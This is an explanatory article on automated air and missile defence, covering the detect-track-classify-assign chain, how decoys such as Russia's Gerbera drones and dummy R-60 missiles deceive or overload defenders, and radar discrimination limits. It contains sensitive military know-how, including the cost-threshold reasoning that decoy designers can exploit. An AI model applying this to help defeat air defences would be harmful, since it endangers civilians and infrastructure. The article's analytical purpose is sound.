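# Decoy swarms against automated missile defence

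## How does an automated air defence decide what to shoot at?

Air and missile defence means finding drones, aircraft and missiles in flight and destroying them before they arrive. Software uses measurements from radars and other sensors to build a picture of the objects in the sky, and crews or computers then direct interceptors at some of those objects. An interceptor is anything fired or flown to destroy an incoming object, from a Patriot missile to a small drone. Attackers try to make the picture less accurate by using decoys, which are objects or signals that can be mistaken for a weapon or that make a weapon harder to pick out.

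On the night of 19 November 2026, Russia attacked Ukraine with a mixture of weapons and decoys. The Ukrainian Air Force listed 84 cruise missiles, which fly on wings and can turn, and 404 drones, including armed Shaheds, Gerberas and a decoy called Parody (UA.News, *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 79 Kh-101 and Kalibr cruise missiles*). Jet engines powered 123 of the drones. Russia also fired ballistic missiles, which a rocket motor sends high into the air before they fall on the target at several times the speed of sound. Their number is uncertain because the Air Force did not disclose it (Rannou, *Russian attacks kill 12, injure 82 across Ukraine over past day*, 2026). Its spokesman spoke of about 20 (Sega, *Русия яростно атакува три моста в Киев*, 2026), and President Zelensky of 27 (24 Chasa, *Зеленски*).

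By 10:30 the next morning, with drones still over the country, the Air Force claimed 462 objects destroyed or neutralised: 79 cruise missiles, 380 drones, and three from a category that combines ballistic missiles with Zircons, which are hypersonic anti-ship missiles. That is about 94 per cent of the cruise missiles, the same share of the drones, and at most 15 per cent of the ballistic missiles. Of the 24 drones not yet accounted for, 21 were jet-powered. These are the defender's own figures, and they count decoys and armed drones together, so they don't show how many of the 380 were weapons, which is the number that matters most here.

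### From a radar echo to a labelled track

An automated defence puts every object it picks up through roughly the same steps. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017) lists them for a warship: detect the object, track it, classify and identify it, rank it against the others, propose a weapon, decide, fire, and check whether the shot worked. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, models much the same chain and traces what each step passes to the next. The decision aid it describes is only a concept, but it is a convenient guide to the process.

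When an armed drone flies toward a power station, radar pulses bounce off it and return an echo. A single echo is weak evidence of a drone, because birds and weather return echoes too. In the model of Jones and colleagues, the first step turns raw sensor data into only a "potential target". The software then requests more data from the sensors, works out what the object might be and where it is, and passes on a validated detection.

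The defence combines further detections into a track, which is its running estimate of one object's position and motion. Hammond puts tracking before classification, while Jones and colleagues classify first and then refine the track. The order matters little, because sensors continue to supply data to both steps. Either way, the result is a labelled track, which all later steps in the chain use.

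The label comes from the classifier, a set of rules or a learned model that assigns each track a type such as cruise missile, attack drone or decoy. Hammond's version first sorts tracks into air and surface, then sorts the air tracks into missiles and aircraft. The next step is to decide whether the object is friend or foe, which he says is typically done manually. He cites the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988 as an example of what correct identification has to prevent.

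Telling weapons from decoys within a raid, which specialists call discrimination, can go wrong in two ways. The classifier can miss a weapon by labelling our drone a decoy or harmless, or it can raise a false alarm by labelling a decoy a weapon, and an interceptor may then go after the decoy. Jones and colleagues point out that the parts of their system run in series, so an early failure prevents all the later steps. A wrong label is in one respect worse than such a failure, because the later steps still run and use it.

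### Which threat comes first

A crew can't use several hundred labelled tracks until something ranks them. The simplest rules that Hammond mentions rank threats by which is closest or which is likely to hit first, and the two can give different orders. A drone 60 kilometres away at 180 km/h is 20 minutes from its target. A cruise missile 120 kilometres away at 900 km/h is eight minutes from its own, so it ranks first by time even though the drone is closer.

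More complete schemes also consider where the object is going and what is there. Once a ballistic missile's motor has burned out, its path depends mostly on gravity and drag, so software can compute a probable impact point and compare it with a list of places worth defending. If the point is in an empty field, the defence can let the missile fall. Drones and cruise missiles can turn, so their heading only suggests their target. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (2009) divides a threat's distance from each defended asset by its speed to get the time to arrival, and gives it a higher "intent" value for an asset if the threat is heading there and has less time to go. The method then weights the result by the asset's priority and pairs threats with assets by a "stable marriage" procedure, which looks for pairings in which no threat and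 asset would both score higher with each other than with their current partners.

Hammond sorts the usual inputs into proximity, capability and intent. Proximity is the object's position relative to the asset, and capability is the damage it could do. Intent is whether whoever controls the object means to do that damage, which a crew has to infer from cues such as flight pattern, an active fire-control radar, the response to an identification query or the political climate. In their review of the field, *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, Roux and van Vuuren (2007) called threat evaluation a poorly defined process for ground-based defence, because it tries to reproduce an operator's judgement in real time and has to infer human intentions from scattered evidence.

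A decoy that flies beside our armed drone has the same distance, speed and heading, and so the same time to impact and apparent target. Most of the clues to intent come from the era of crewed aircraft and are little help in judging either machine. The defence must therefore tell them apart mainly by capability, which it estimates largely from the classifier's label. If that label is wrong, even a ranking scheme that calculates correctly will put a well-placed decoy near the top of the list.

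Hammond writes that combat systems often rely on "if-then" rules, and that yes-or-no answers lead to errors when the sensor data are uncertain. He proposes an evidential network, which can leave some of the belief unassigned. Suppose the evidence supports "weapon" with a weight of 0.5 and "decoy" with 0.1, leaving 0.4 undecided. The method carries the undecided part through the calculation and splits it equally only when somebody needs a decision, giving 0.7 for weapon and 0.3 for decoy. Hammond concedes that this requires much heavier mathematics, and his model was a prototype that still needed development.

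### Matching interceptors to threats

No single interceptor suits everything in a raid like that of November. Against it Ukraine used mobile fire groups, small interceptors, F-16 fighters and Western air-defence systems, according to iDNES.cz's *Ukrajina se lepší v sestřelování tryskových šáhedů. Jenže Rusové už vyvinuli nové*. The main classes, with the American systems that deal with longer-range missiles, are these:

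| Class of interceptor | Threat it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guns, often on trucks | Slow, low-flying drones | Ukraine's mobile fire groups |
| Interceptor drones | Attack drones | Small interceptors in Ukraine |
| Missiles from fighter aircraft | Cruise missiles and drones | F-16, Mirage and MiG fighters |
| Surface-to-air missiles | Aircraft, cruise missiles and, for some types, shorter-range ballistic missiles | Patriot |
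| High-altitude missiles | Short- to intermediate-range ballistic missiles late in flight | THAAD |
| Midcourse interceptors | Long-range ballistic missiles in space | Ground-based Midcourse Defense in Alaska |
| Space-based interceptors | Ballistic and hypersonic missiles, from boost to glide | In development in the United States |

Almost anything in the upper half of the table can in principle bring down a drone. Far fewer systems can stop a ballistic missile, and they may have no interceptors left. iDNES.cz mentions Ukraine's shortage of Patriot missiles, and Zelensky said that defence against ballistic missiles depends largely on deliveries from partners. The low share of ballistic missiles stopped in November may therefore reflect a shortage of interceptors as much as any fault in the decision chain.

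Weapon assignment pairs interceptors with threats. It uses the ranked list and the state of the defence's own weapons: where they are, what they can reach, how many interceptors each site has ready (its magazine), and how many fire channels are free. Each fire channel can guide interceptors against one target at a time. The output is a proposed pairing and its time window.

Planners first have to choose what they want. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) names two possible aims: to preserve as much as possible of the value of the defended assets, or to leave as little as possible of the threats' value alive. In its standard form the second aim means making this sum small:

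$$\sum_i V_i \prod_j (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $V_i$ is the danger the defence assigns to threat $i$, $p_{ij}$ is the chance that one interceptor of type $j$ destroys it, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of those interceptors fired at it. Each additional shot multiplies the threat's chance of survival by a factor below one.

Roux and van Vuuren distinguish two ways to assign weapons to threats. The software can work down a ranked list, giving each threat the best weapon left, or it can consider all the threats together. In an invented example, threat A has a value of 10 and threat B a value of 9. The defence has one missile, with a 90 per cent chance of stopping A and 80 per cent of stopping B, and one gun, with 80 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. The first method gives A the missile and B the gun, which leaves an expected surviving threat value of 9.1. The second method swaps the weapons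 and reduces that to 3.8. If the classifier puts B's chance of being armed at only one in ten, B's value drops to 0.9 and the missile is better used against A, which leaves 1.81 rather than 2.18.

Considering all targets and weapons together is better in principle but hard to compute. Roux and van Vuuren cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The system must also update its answer as the raid changes. Practical systems therefore take shortcuts. In one described in a US patent, *Knowledge based automatic threat evaluation and weapon assignment*, software computes a threat index. If the index reaches a threshold, the software runs a trial intercept calculation and recommends weapons in order of shortest time to intercept, regardless of the type of target or weapon. This method is fast and easy to check, but it can match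 a scarce missile to an object that a gun could have handled.

### Firing, checking, and the time for all of it

If the crew or the software accepts the proposal, the engagement step turns it into orders and a fire command. Sensors then observe the target again. In the model of Jones and colleagues, the last step uses this new data and authorises another attack if the target is still flying. This check can establish that an object has gone, but not that it was a weapon, which is one reason totals like the Air Force's 380 are hard to interpret.

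The time available for all this varies widely. Jones and colleagues estimated flight times for several weapons by dividing range by speed. By their figures, Iran's Shahed-129, a different aircraft from the one-way Shaheds used in Ukraine, takes about 58 minutes to cover 170 kilometres, while the Iranian ballistic missile Khalij Fars covers 300 kilometres in just under five. Their table should be treated with caution, since it also lists a range of 12,000 kilometres for the DF-21D, a medium-range Chinese missile. The flight times are measured from launch, but the defence can respond only after detection. At the same speeds, a radar that first detected each object 100 kilometres away would leave about 34 minutes for the drone and about 97 seconds for the missile. A low-flying drone may stay below the radar's horizon until it is much closer, which would leave less than 34 minutes.

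With half an hour to stop a drone, a crew can ask for a second sensor, wait for a better track, and try a gun first while keeping an interceptor missile in reserve. If an incoming missile hits 97 seconds after the first radar echo, the crew has to fit every step into that time, including the interceptor's flight, and may not have time for a second attempt. Sega put the November raid at seven hours, and Zelensky described missile strikes every 20 to 30 minutes during it, so crews could face drones with plenty of time left and missiles with almost none.

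### Decision aids, automatic fire and machine learning

Short deadlines are the main argument for automation, which can take different forms. A decision aid ranks threats and proposes weapons, and a person decides. An operator-supervised system can select and engage targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The same equipment may do both. Hammond writes that modern fire-control systems can rank threats manually, automatically or in some combination, as the warfare officers choose. He adds that a person in the loop may catch an error but may also take more time than is available.

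Roux and van Vuuren found that, as of 2007, ships often used fully automated systems. Ships mostly defend themselves, and their main threat is missiles launched from a distance. On land, where one defence covers several scattered sites of different priority, the software supported an operator's decisions. Jones and colleagues instead varied automation with stress, simulating human decisions under low stress, assisted decisions under moderate stress and a fully automated chain under high stress.

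An automated air defence can choose targets without machine learning. Fixed rules can fire a weapon automatically, and a learned model's role can be limited to giving advice. An engineer sets a rule's thresholds and somebody has to change them by hand, whereas a learned model derives its parameters from examples. Rahman (2025) argues in *Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence* that learned models will therefore adapt to new missiles and countermeasures where fixed ones cannot. The argument is reasonable but limited, because a model learns only from the examples it gets, and a new decoy may resemble none of them.

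Rahman's evidence is weak, however. He based his comparison on a simulation in which he assumed a false-positive rate of 0.5 with AI and 0.15 without, and a false-negative rate of 0.2 with AI and 0.10 without. Yet in the abstract he credits the AI systems with better false-positive rates. A simulation with assumed error rates cannot show how any real defence performs. He also states that Patriot and THAAD can detect and track missiles without human intervention, but this does not settle whether either uses a learned classifier, since conventional software can also detect and track missiles.

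The clearest official statements about planned systems concern Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States wants to build over its own territory. Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) explains that today's American air defences come as packages of sensor, interceptor and command system. Golden Dome would separate these parts so that any sensor could serve whichever launcher is best placed. That would enlarge the assignment problem. It would also extend the reach of a mistake, because the system could act on one wrong label by committing an interceptor far from the radar that produced the track.

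Officials want to use AI in missile defence. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that the design aims to manage threats at machine speed and that the Pentagon's research chief wants an open architecture able to take in AI. It also reports that a general at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, wants to move beyond systems that wait for decisions at human speed. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior commanders see a key role for AI in command and control. These aims do not establish which step would use a learned model, whether the model would advise or fire, or how often it would mistake a decoy for a warhead.

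The tests so far do not fill the gap. A general quoted in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) said the first large ones were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and launchers. A working link shows that a track can reach a launcher, but not that the track is labelled correctly. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the first stage, due in 2028, could be little more than the existing midcourse defence in Alaska with a few alterations, such as Patriot and THAAD batteries.

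Outsiders will probably not learn much more soon. Roux and van Vuuren noted in 2007 that developers usually keep the inner workings of such systems secret. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that his office shares the architecture with its stakeholders but intentionally says little about it in public, to avoid forewarning an adversary (MeriTalk, *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*). This is a sensible precaution against people who design decoys, but it also means the public cannot check how well the software recognises them.

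## How do decoys deceive or overload a defence?

A decoy can interfere with any step between the first radar echo and the launch of an interceptor. It can cause the classifier to label it a weapon. Decoys can also saturate the defence, which means that more objects arrive together than it can track, assess or engage in the time it has. The labels then hardly matter, because the defence runs out of time to use them.

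MITRE D3FEND's *Ballistic Missile Spoof*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, covers both deception and overload. It adds that the defence processes false objects as if they were real until later discrimination corrects the error. Even a decoy that fools the defence for only one minute therefore takes up a minute of its time.

### The main kinds

The simplest decoy is a cheap aircraft that resembles a weapon. Russia's Gerbera, a light drone made of plywood and foam, imitates the larger Shahed attack drone, according to Odessa Journal's *Plywood "Gerbera" with foreign electronics*. The defence knows the drone's position and speed but can't be sure which type it is.

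An emitter can also create a false position. It transmits radio energy towards the radar, whose receiver then registers an echo from a place where nothing is flying, and the defence may send an interceptor there. The transmission may instead hide a real echo in noise, so that the defence can detect the interference but cannot locate the weapon.

Clouds of metal foil can clutter a radar picture without a transmitter. On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped bundles of foil-covered paper strips, which the British called Window and armed forces now call chaff. German radar operators could no longer pick out individual bombers for the guns and night fighters. The Royal Air Force lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent in its earlier raids on the city. The advantage shrank within months, as German fighters adopted tactics that relied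 less on close ground control and received a radar that the existing strips did not disturb. Over Nuremberg in March 1944, the British lost 95 of 795 bombers.

In space, a missile can release light objects, such as balloons, beside its warhead. With no air to slow them, the balloons and the warhead follow the same path, so a defence can't tell them apart by motion alone. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes close copies of the warhead from "traffic decoys", which are poor copies but come in much larger numbers. Once the objects fall back into the atmosphere, drag slows the light ones more than the warhead, so a decoy meant to work there has to be heavier and survive the heat.

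The attacker can also make the weapon look like a decoy, which CSIS calls antisimulation. In space, this can mean enclosing the real warhead in a balloon so that it resembles the empty balloons around it. Missing a disguised warhead is usually far worse for the defence than the false alarm an ordinary decoy causes. Ordinary decoys can also make the disguise more effective. After wasting interceptors on them, defenders will be tempted to require stronger evidence before classifying anything as a weapon, and a stricter standard makes them more likely to dismiss the warhead in the balloon.

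### What a decoy takes from the defence

A radar must observe each object repeatedly to track it, and both radar time and computing capacity are limited. Every additional object uses some of that capacity, however it is classified. The radar may then update its other tracks less often, which makes the estimated positions of those objects less certain. A decoy can have this effect without resembling a weapon, as long as the radar can detect it.

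Taking up a fire channel is harder for a decoy, because the defence must first decide to engage it. The channel then stays occupied until the interceptor arrives and the sensors have checked the result, and a cruise missile may pass through in the meantime.

Operators spend most of their attention on tracks that the classifier cannot clearly label as decoy or weapon. For these, somebody has to request data from a second sensor, look at a camera image or ask a neighbouring unit. A half-convincing decoy may therefore take up more of a crew's time than an excellent one, which the crew would shoot at without further checks.

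The magazine is the only one of these resources that does not recover when the raid ends. Interceptors fired at decoys are unavailable for the next raid unless the battery has been resupplied. MITRE D3FEND's definition allows for both effects, since the defence may be busy when the real strike comes or may have less left afterwards. How much the lost ammunition matters depends on what the crew fired, because a Patriot missile is harder to replace than a burst from a truck-mounted gun.

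A decoy can also help the attacker even if the defence doesn't fire at it. Crews often keep some radars silent until they need them, because anyone with a suitable receiver can locate a radar that is transmitting. Decoys that look like a raid give crews a reason to switch those radars on.

Israel used decoy drones against Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley on 9 June 1982. The drones looked like attacking aircraft, and the Syrian crews turned on their radars and fired at them. Israeli forces then struck the batteries, partly with missiles that home on radar transmissions. By the usual count, Israel destroyed 17 of 19 batteries that day and lost no aircraft to them. It also helped that Israel had watched the sites with reconnaissance drones and jammed Syrian communications, and that many of the batteries had stayed in the same positions for a long time.

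Russia appears to use one type of small delta-winged drone both to find Ukrainian air-defence positions and to overload them, according to Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, as reported in Odessa Journal's *Main Intelligence Directorate reveals new Russian drone*. The Gerbera drone can do similar work and can also record where other drones hit. A crew that shoots down such a drone may already have given away its own position.

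### The mixed record of decoys on ballistic missiles

People who expect decoys to defeat missile defence have usually been thinking of ballistic missiles. CSIS associates the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, with the long-standing view that any state able to build a long-range missile could easily add decoys that work. CSIS responds by citing the history of states that tried to develop such decoys.

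In 1961 Soviet engineers tested an experimental Soviet missile defence against inflatable decoys, a jammer, and a covering meant to reduce the warhead's radar echo. According to Grigory Kisunko, who designed the defence, its operators distinguished the balloons from the missile and intercepted it early, the covering failed to open, and a change in the radar's pulses defeated the jammer. Kisunko was judging his own system, and the institute that built the decoys gave a more favourable account, in which a state commission thought highly of all three projects after further flights. CSIS does not claim to know which account is right.

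American programmes also struggled. By 1967 only the Titan II force carried dedicated countermeasures, and the first chaff dispenser for the Minuteman missile did not fully hide the warhead in tests. The US Navy spent nearly three years on a package for its Polaris missile that turned out to be useless against the Soviet defence it was supposed to be designed for. The jammers and chaff worked at the wrong frequencies, and the decoys were too small for the Soviet radars to detect. By 1978 the main American programme for re-entry vehicles and penetration aids (devices that help a warhead get past a defence) had cost more than $1.9 billion, or $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars.

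Chaff and decoys were also heavy, and took up so much of a missile's payload that planners began to ask why it shouldn't carry more real warheads instead. A second warhead gets past a defence at least as well as a decoy, and can also destroy a target. In 1969 the US Air Force concluded that the least risky attack on a sophisticated defence would use only warheads.

CSIS concludes that the main expense is finding out whether a decoy works. That takes flight tests, measurement radars and good intelligence about the other side's defence, and the other side can then secretly change its software. This is a persuasive argument that it is hard to be confident in a decoy, but it is weaker evidence that decoys fail, since nobody has fired these systems in a nuclear war and much about their performance is still secret. Nuclear planners also needed to be nearly certain in advance, whereas Russia can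 lose most of its decoy drones, see what happened and change the next batch. By one account, it sends dozens of them into Ukraine almost every night (Euromaidan Press' *Russia equips decoy Gerbera drones with explosive payloads*).

### Why a poor imitation can be enough

A crew does not have to believe that an object is a weapon before it fires. It only has to think that ignoring the object would be the worse bet. Let $p$ be the chance that the object is armed, $L$ the damage it would do if it got through, $k$ the chance that an interceptor stops it, and $c$ the value of the interceptor, including whatever else it might have stopped. On average, firing is worthwhile when

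$$p \, k \, L > c$$

In an invented case with $L = 100$, $k = 0.8$ and $c = 8$, the crew should fire whenever $p$ is above 0.1. A decoy therefore succeeds if the crew is less than 90 per cent sure that it is harmless, which is a much lower standard than passing for a weapon.

A decoy is even harder to rule out when many of the drones in a raid are armed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* reports that Shahed-type strike drones made up about 60 per cent of Russian drone launches in late 2025. If all the others were unarmed (some were not), a crew that knew nothing else about a drone would start with a probability of $p = 0.6$ that it was armed. To bring that down to 0.1, the crew would need evidence 13.5 times as likely to come from a decoy as from an armed drone. A blurred camera image or a slightly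 low speed is unlikely to be that strong.

The threshold rises as the magazine empties, because each remaining interceptor becomes more valuable. If $c$ rises to 40 in the same example, the crew should fire only when $p$ is above 0.5, and it will let through objects it would have shot at an hour earlier. Some of these may be leakers, meaning weapons that get through the defence. An early wave of decoys can therefore help a later weapon that does not resemble a decoy.

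With a nuclear warhead, $L$ is so large that the threshold is close to zero. Crude traffic decoys in space rely on this. The defender must fire an interceptor at even a bad copy if it cannot rule out that the object will destroy a city.

The rule is a simplification, since no crew has exact values for any of these quantities. But it shows two ways an attacker can make a decoy harder to ignore without improving the imitation. Arming some of the decoys raises $p$ for all of them, and making a decoy look more dangerous raises its apparent $L$. Russia did both in 2026, though not necessarily for that reason.

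### The Gerbera-2

A defence cannot safely ignore a drone just because a classifier recognises it as a Gerbera, since it may be armed. This was true even of the original Gerbera. War & Sanctions' *Gerbera* (2025), an entry in HUR's database, lists it as a false target, a loitering munition and a reconnaissance drone. NV's *Cheap Russian decoy drones can now carry explosive warheads* recounts that the makers showed it could take a warhead when they presented it.

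Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as Flash who advises Ukraine's defence minister, later reported foam decoys carrying 3 to 5 kilograms of explosive. A Ukrainian outlet cited by Euromaidan Press said the explosive looked crudely fitted, which could point to a local modification. In February 2026, Beskrestnov described a Gerbera that had carried a smaller drone towards the front, according to United24 Media. OSMP, an online collection of annotated munitions photographs, says a Gerbera's batteries vary depending on whether it is used for attack, reconnaissance, relaying signals or as a decoy. Such differences are hardly detectable by radar, although they can be seen in wreckage.

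In November 2026 HUR published details of an enlarged version, the Gerbera-2. It has a wingspan of 3 metres instead of 1.8 and a range of up to 1,200 kilometres, twice that of the original. Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* reports that it carries a 25-kilogram warhead.

HUR attributes the 25-kilogram maximum to the Russian side, and says the drone it examined carried a 10-kilogram warhead and bags of incendiary material (UNN's *Russia is using new "Gerbera" with extended range*). RMF24's *Rosja modyfikuje swojego drona-wabika. Co się zmieniło?* reports that Ukraine has so far confirmed charges of up to 10 kilograms, and that a Gerbera-2 found on a Polish beach on 14 September had a 4-kilogram charge. Polish prosecutors confirmed that this drone carried a fragmentation warhead with a detonator (Gândul's *Dronă rusească cu focos exploziv, descoperită pe o plajă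 din Polonia*). Some Gerbera-2s are therefore certainly armed, but the public evidence for a 25-kilogram warhead is a Russian specification.

The difference matters to a crew with few interceptors. As a rough approximation, suppose that damage is proportional to warhead weight and that the earlier figure of 100 is the damage from a Shahed's 50-kilogram warhead. With $k$ and $c$ at their first values, a drone that might carry 25 kilograms is worth an interceptor if the chance that it is armed is above 20 per cent. For 10 kilograms, the chance must be above 50 per cent. For 4 kilograms, that interceptor is never worth firing, although a cheaper one might be. Real damage depends heavily on what the drone hits, and a 4-kilogram warhead can do a great deal of harm if it explodes among people or beside a transformer.

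This ambiguity adds to Russia's costs. HUR notes that the Gerbera's equipment has gradually become more like that of the much more expensive Geran, the Russian version of the Shahed. The examined Gerbera-2 even had a rear-facing camera for spotting interceptor drones, which suggests that attracting them was not its only job.

It is also unclear whether Russia armed the Gerbera to protect its unarmed decoys. A long-range light attack drone is useful in itself, and HUR thinks the range may point to use beyond Ukraine. But the defender faces the same difficulty whatever the motive. Once some Gerberas carry warheads, the crew can no longer assume a drone is harmless because a classifier has correctly identified it as a Gerbera.

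### A dummy missile on a real weapon

The other case began with a real weapon, the R-60, a Soviet heat-seeking air-to-air missile. In December 2025 HUR reported that Russia had adapted it for launch from a Shahed. According to Ukrinform's *Russia adapts Soviet R-60 missile for Geranium*, the main purpose was to endanger the Ukrainian aircraft that hunt drones. On 30 March 2026 Beskrestnov published a photograph of a Shahed carrying a dummy R-60 (Euromaidan Press' *Russia putting decoy missiles on Shaheds to distract defenders from real ones* (2026)).

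He thought that the dummy missile was there to frighten pilots and attract interceptor units. Fenix Insight's *Geran-2 with dummy R-60 series missile* (2026) gives much the same explanation. Either reaction helps the attacker. If a helicopter crew stays away, the whole group of drones meets less resistance. If interceptor teams rush towards the drone carrying the dummy, the drones around it may get through.

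Khomenko's *Why Is Russia Putting Fake Air-to-Air Missiles on Shahed Drones?* cites a report by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that the drone carried the dummy missile alongside its standard warhead. If so, a classifier would be right to label the drone a weapon, and destroying it would be useful. The dummy affects how the defence ranks its targets, by making one armed drone look more urgent than the others.

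Defenders waste interceptors when several teams go after the same decoy. Beskrestnov pointed out that Ukraine has many interceptor units in different services and agencies, and that all of them would want to destroy a target as "important" as a drone that appears to carry a missile (Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*). He asked for ways to recognise the fakes. Coordinating target assignments across the teams would also help, even if nobody had noticed that the missile was fake.

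A dummy missile deters pilots only if they fear the real one, and the evidence that the real one threatens aircraft is thin and partly contradictory. OSW, a Polish research centre, noted in February 2026 that Ukraine had lost a Mi-24 helicopter and that some sources blamed a missile fired from a Shahed. In May, Euromaidan Press' *Russia's drones are trying to dogfight. They probably can't beat F-16s* (2026) reported no known case of a jet or helicopter being shot down this way, and said that fast jets were probably safe but slower aircraft might not be. Ukraine's top commander has said that helicopters sometimes shoot down up to 40 per cent of the drones in their area, so even a little extra caution among their crews could be worth more to Russia than the price of a dummy.

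Defense Express also considered whether Russia was testing how a missile-shaped load affects the drone's flight, but noted that such a test would be easier over Russian territory, where engineers can collect the flight data. Deception seems more likely, but the evidence for it is only the appearance of a wreck and what the dummy would plausibly do. Neither Beskrestnov nor Fenix Insight describes a helicopter turning back, or an interceptor leaving a more dangerous drone alone, because of a dummy missile.

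## How well can radar and machine learning tell decoys from weapons?

A radar sends out radio waves and measures their echo. It cannot weigh an object or see inside it, so a classifier has to infer from the echo whether a drone carries explosive or whether a cone in space is a warhead. Researchers regularly report classifiers that are right more than 90 per cent of the time, but none of the tests described below compared a weapon with a decoy built to resemble it.

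### What a radar can measure

The strength of a radar echo depends on the object's size, shape and material, and on its angle to the radar. Weight has no effect, so a light object can return as strong an echo as a heavy one. A small drone and a large bird can also return equally strong echoes.

Speed is more informative. A radar works it out from successive positions, and also from the Doppler shift, which is the change in the frequency of an echo from a moving object. For an object approaching at speed $v$, the shift is

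$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a drone approaching at 50 metres per second (180 km/h) shifts the echo by about 3,300 hertz. The track also shows how the object turns, climbs and accelerates. Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *AirGuard*, cite a line of earlier work that used such motion to separate drones from birds.

Moving parts add their own shifts. The tip of a propeller blade might move at 150 metres per second relative to the drone, first towards the radar and then away from it, which spreads part of the echo by up to 10,000 hertz on either side of the main shift. Engineers call this pattern micro-Doppler. According to *Bistatic Micro-Doppler Analysis of a Vertical Takeoff and Landing (VTOL) Drone* (2025), it can reveal how many propellers a drone has, their type and how fast each one turns. However, blades that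 turn squarely across the line of sight barely shift the echo.

A hovering drone with a heavy load has to push down more air than an empty one, so its propellers work harder. *Drone Carry-on Weight and Wind Flow Assessment via Micro-Doppler Analysis* (2025) uses micro-Doppler to assess the weight a drone is carrying. Knowing whether a drone carries a warhead would be very useful, but the link between load and propeller effort is probably weaker for winged aircraft, because the wings carry most of the load. Ballistic targets can also spin and wobble in space, in ways that depend on how their mass is distributed. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) cites earlier work on extracting these motions from radar data.

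A radar with fine enough resolution can also measure an object's length along the line of sight. It adds up the echo at each distance to produce a range profile, a one-dimensional outline with peaks where the object reflects strongly. A 100-metre ship seen 60 degrees off its bow fills about 50 metres of the profile, ignoring its width, so the outline changes whenever the ship turns. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026) point out in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* that different objects can have similar profiles from some angles. Inverse synthetic aperture radar uses the target's rotation to build a two-dimensional image, which shows more of the shape, but the radar has to watch the target long enough for it to turn.

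Some of these measurements follow from mass and propulsion, and these are the ones that cost an attacker most to imitate. For a given airframe, the power needed to overcome drag rises roughly with the cube of speed, so a decoy that has to fly twice as fast needs about eight times the power. A cheap propeller-driven decoy can't pass for a jet drone or a cruise missile for long. For an object falling back into the atmosphere, the deceleration from drag is

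$$a = \frac{\rho v^2}{2\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{m}{C_D A}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $m$ the object's mass, $A$ its frontal area and $C_D$ a number that depends on its shape. If a decoy has the same shape and size as a warhead but a tenth of the mass, drag slows it ten times as hard at the same height and speed. The attacker can add weight, but then the missile carries less of everything else.

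*Robin Radar plays a cat-and-mouse game with smarter drones* (Van der Ceelen, 2026) reports the view of the Dutch company's chief technology officer that a drone's mass, motors and propellers cannot be removed, and that a neural network can recognise them from micro-Doppler. This is a vendor's view of its own product, though the physics is sound. The argument is stronger for telling drones from birds than for telling decoys from weapons, because a decoy such as the Gerbera also has a motor and a propeller.

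### Missed weapons and false alarms

A classifier usually reduces its measurements to a score, with higher values for objects that look more like weapons. Somebody then chooses a threshold, and every object that scores above it gets the label "weapon". Lowering the threshold reduces missed weapons but increases false alarms.

In a hypothetical raid of 20 weapons and 40 decoys, suppose a classifier recognises 95 per cent of the weapons and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the decoys. It labels 23 objects as weapons, of which 19 are weapons and 4 are decoys. The defence does not fire at the one weapon it missed, and others may still get through if interceptors fail.

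How much the errors change as the threshold moves depends on how far apart the scores of weapons and decoys lie. Weiner and Rocklin (1994), in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, give a simple way to express this. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Then a single number describes the classifier:

$$d = \frac{\mu_W - \mu_D}{\sigma}$$

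Here $\mu_W$ and $\mu_D$ are the average scores of weapons and decoys, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation they share. At $d = 0$ the classifier is guessing. The one in the example has a $d$ of about 2.9, and with the same sensors and software the defence could choose any of these settings, among others:

| Threshold | Weapons recognised | Weapons missed, of 20 | Decoys flagged, of 40 | Objects labelled "weapon" |
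|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 0.2 | 11 | 31 |
| Middle | 95% | 1 | 4 | 23 |
| High | 81% | 3.8 | 0.8 | 17 |

The figures are averages over many such raids. Moving from the middle setting to the low one reduces missed weapons by 0.8 per raid and adds seven false alarms. That is worthwhile if the weapons are nuclear, but not if the defender has almost run out of interceptors. Weiner and Rocklin similarly argue that a defence of cities has to miss very few weapons, while a defence of many missile silos can miss more but has to be cheap.

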